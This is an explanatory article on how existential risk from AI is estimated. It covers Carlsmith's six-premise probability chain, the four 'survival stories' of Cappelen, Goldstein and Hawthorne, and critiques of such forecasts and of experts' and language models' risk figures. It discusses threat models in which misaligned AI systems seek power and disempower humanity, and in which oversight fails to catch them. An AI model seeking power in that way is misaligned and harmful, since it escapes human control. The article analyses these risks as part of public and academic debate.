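### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith reached his estimate by giving a probability to each of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful agents become possible and affordable | 65% |
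| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith published this figure in 2021 and stressed that the inputs were rough and subjective. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

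Reviewers who put their own probabilities into the same chain got very different results. Soares got more than 77%, while Thorstad got less than one in a million. The method helps people find where they disagree but does little to settle their disagreements.

Yudkowsky has long argued that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the answer downwards, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain. If the right probability for each of six steps is 97%, the product is 83%, but someone who cautiously gives each step 80% gets 26%. The calculation also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one of the steps, such as the breakdown of a machine that never sought power.

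Soares would instead calculate the chance of survival, because he thinks survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs six successes, each with an 80% chance, its chance of surviving is 26%. Whether this is fairer than Carlsmith's calculation depends on whether all six successes are necessary. One company's carelessness might not be fatal if its rivals or a regulator caught the mistake.

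### Multiplying the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They describe four ways that could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
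- **Cultural plateau:** People could build extremely powerful AI, but they ban the research.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** Some extremely powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these would be enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and his colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

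They find serious obstacles to all four ways of avoiding catastrophe. If a technical barrier blocks the path to more powerful AI, existing AI may help researchers overcome it. Companies and countries that expect to profit from powerful AI have a reason to resist or break a ban. Even a machine that isn't hostile may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist.

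Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and his colleagues multiply the probabilities of the things that have to go wrong. The two approaches tend to give different answers because readers have to be persuaded of different things. Doubt about Carlsmith's steps towards disaster lowers the estimated risk, while doubt that the rescues in *AI Survival Stories* would work raises it.

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises together have a probability of 0.4 × 0.65, or 26%. This implies roughly a 74% chance that alignment, or something close to it, will prevent serious harm. Somebody who had just read about the obstacles to alignment might put that chance at only 30%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total probability of catastrophe would then rise from 5% to about 14%.

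Both methods should give the same probability for the same outcome if the estimates are consistent. If a person gets 5% with one method and 40% with the other, at least one set of estimates is wrong, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

The four survival stories may also fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each story has a 50% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. The risk of catastrophe is then 6% in the careful world and 66% in the careless one, or 36% on average. Giving each story the average failure rate of 70% and multiplying would yield only 24%.

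### What the numbers can tell a reader

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no record of similar cases, like the millions of earlier crashes that insurers use to predict car crashes, and no tested theory, like the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Christiano agrees that this kind of evidence is lacking and says that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise objects that such figures give personal beliefs an air of scientific authority.

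Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In work published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million among people who answered with odds. AI researchers have thought more about the subject, but the 56-year gap between their dates for the automation of tasks and of occupations suggests that wording affects their answers too.

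Agreement can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models had probably learned the figure from published polls, so their answers added almost no independent evidence. The same is true of people who repeat 10% because they heard it from Hinton or read it in a survey.

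An estimate is also hard to interpret without its outcome, deadline and conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone "within the next decade". A summary in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the deadline to "this decade", which would more than double the yearly risk. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but AI Impacts' question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

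*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates of about 50% from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, with no stated deadline, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano's September figures, which Infobae reports as 4% within one year and 15% within three, are for a catastrophic loss of control, not extinction. Averaging these estimates would not be meaningful because they cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions.

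The estimates are more useful for comparing one person's answers under different conditions. The gap between a 10% risk with rapid progress and a 2% risk with slow progress shows that the experts think speed matters a great deal, though nobody can confirm either figure. Christiano's even odds apply only to the fastest and easiest way of building AI, and he expects the risk to be lower if people choose another way.
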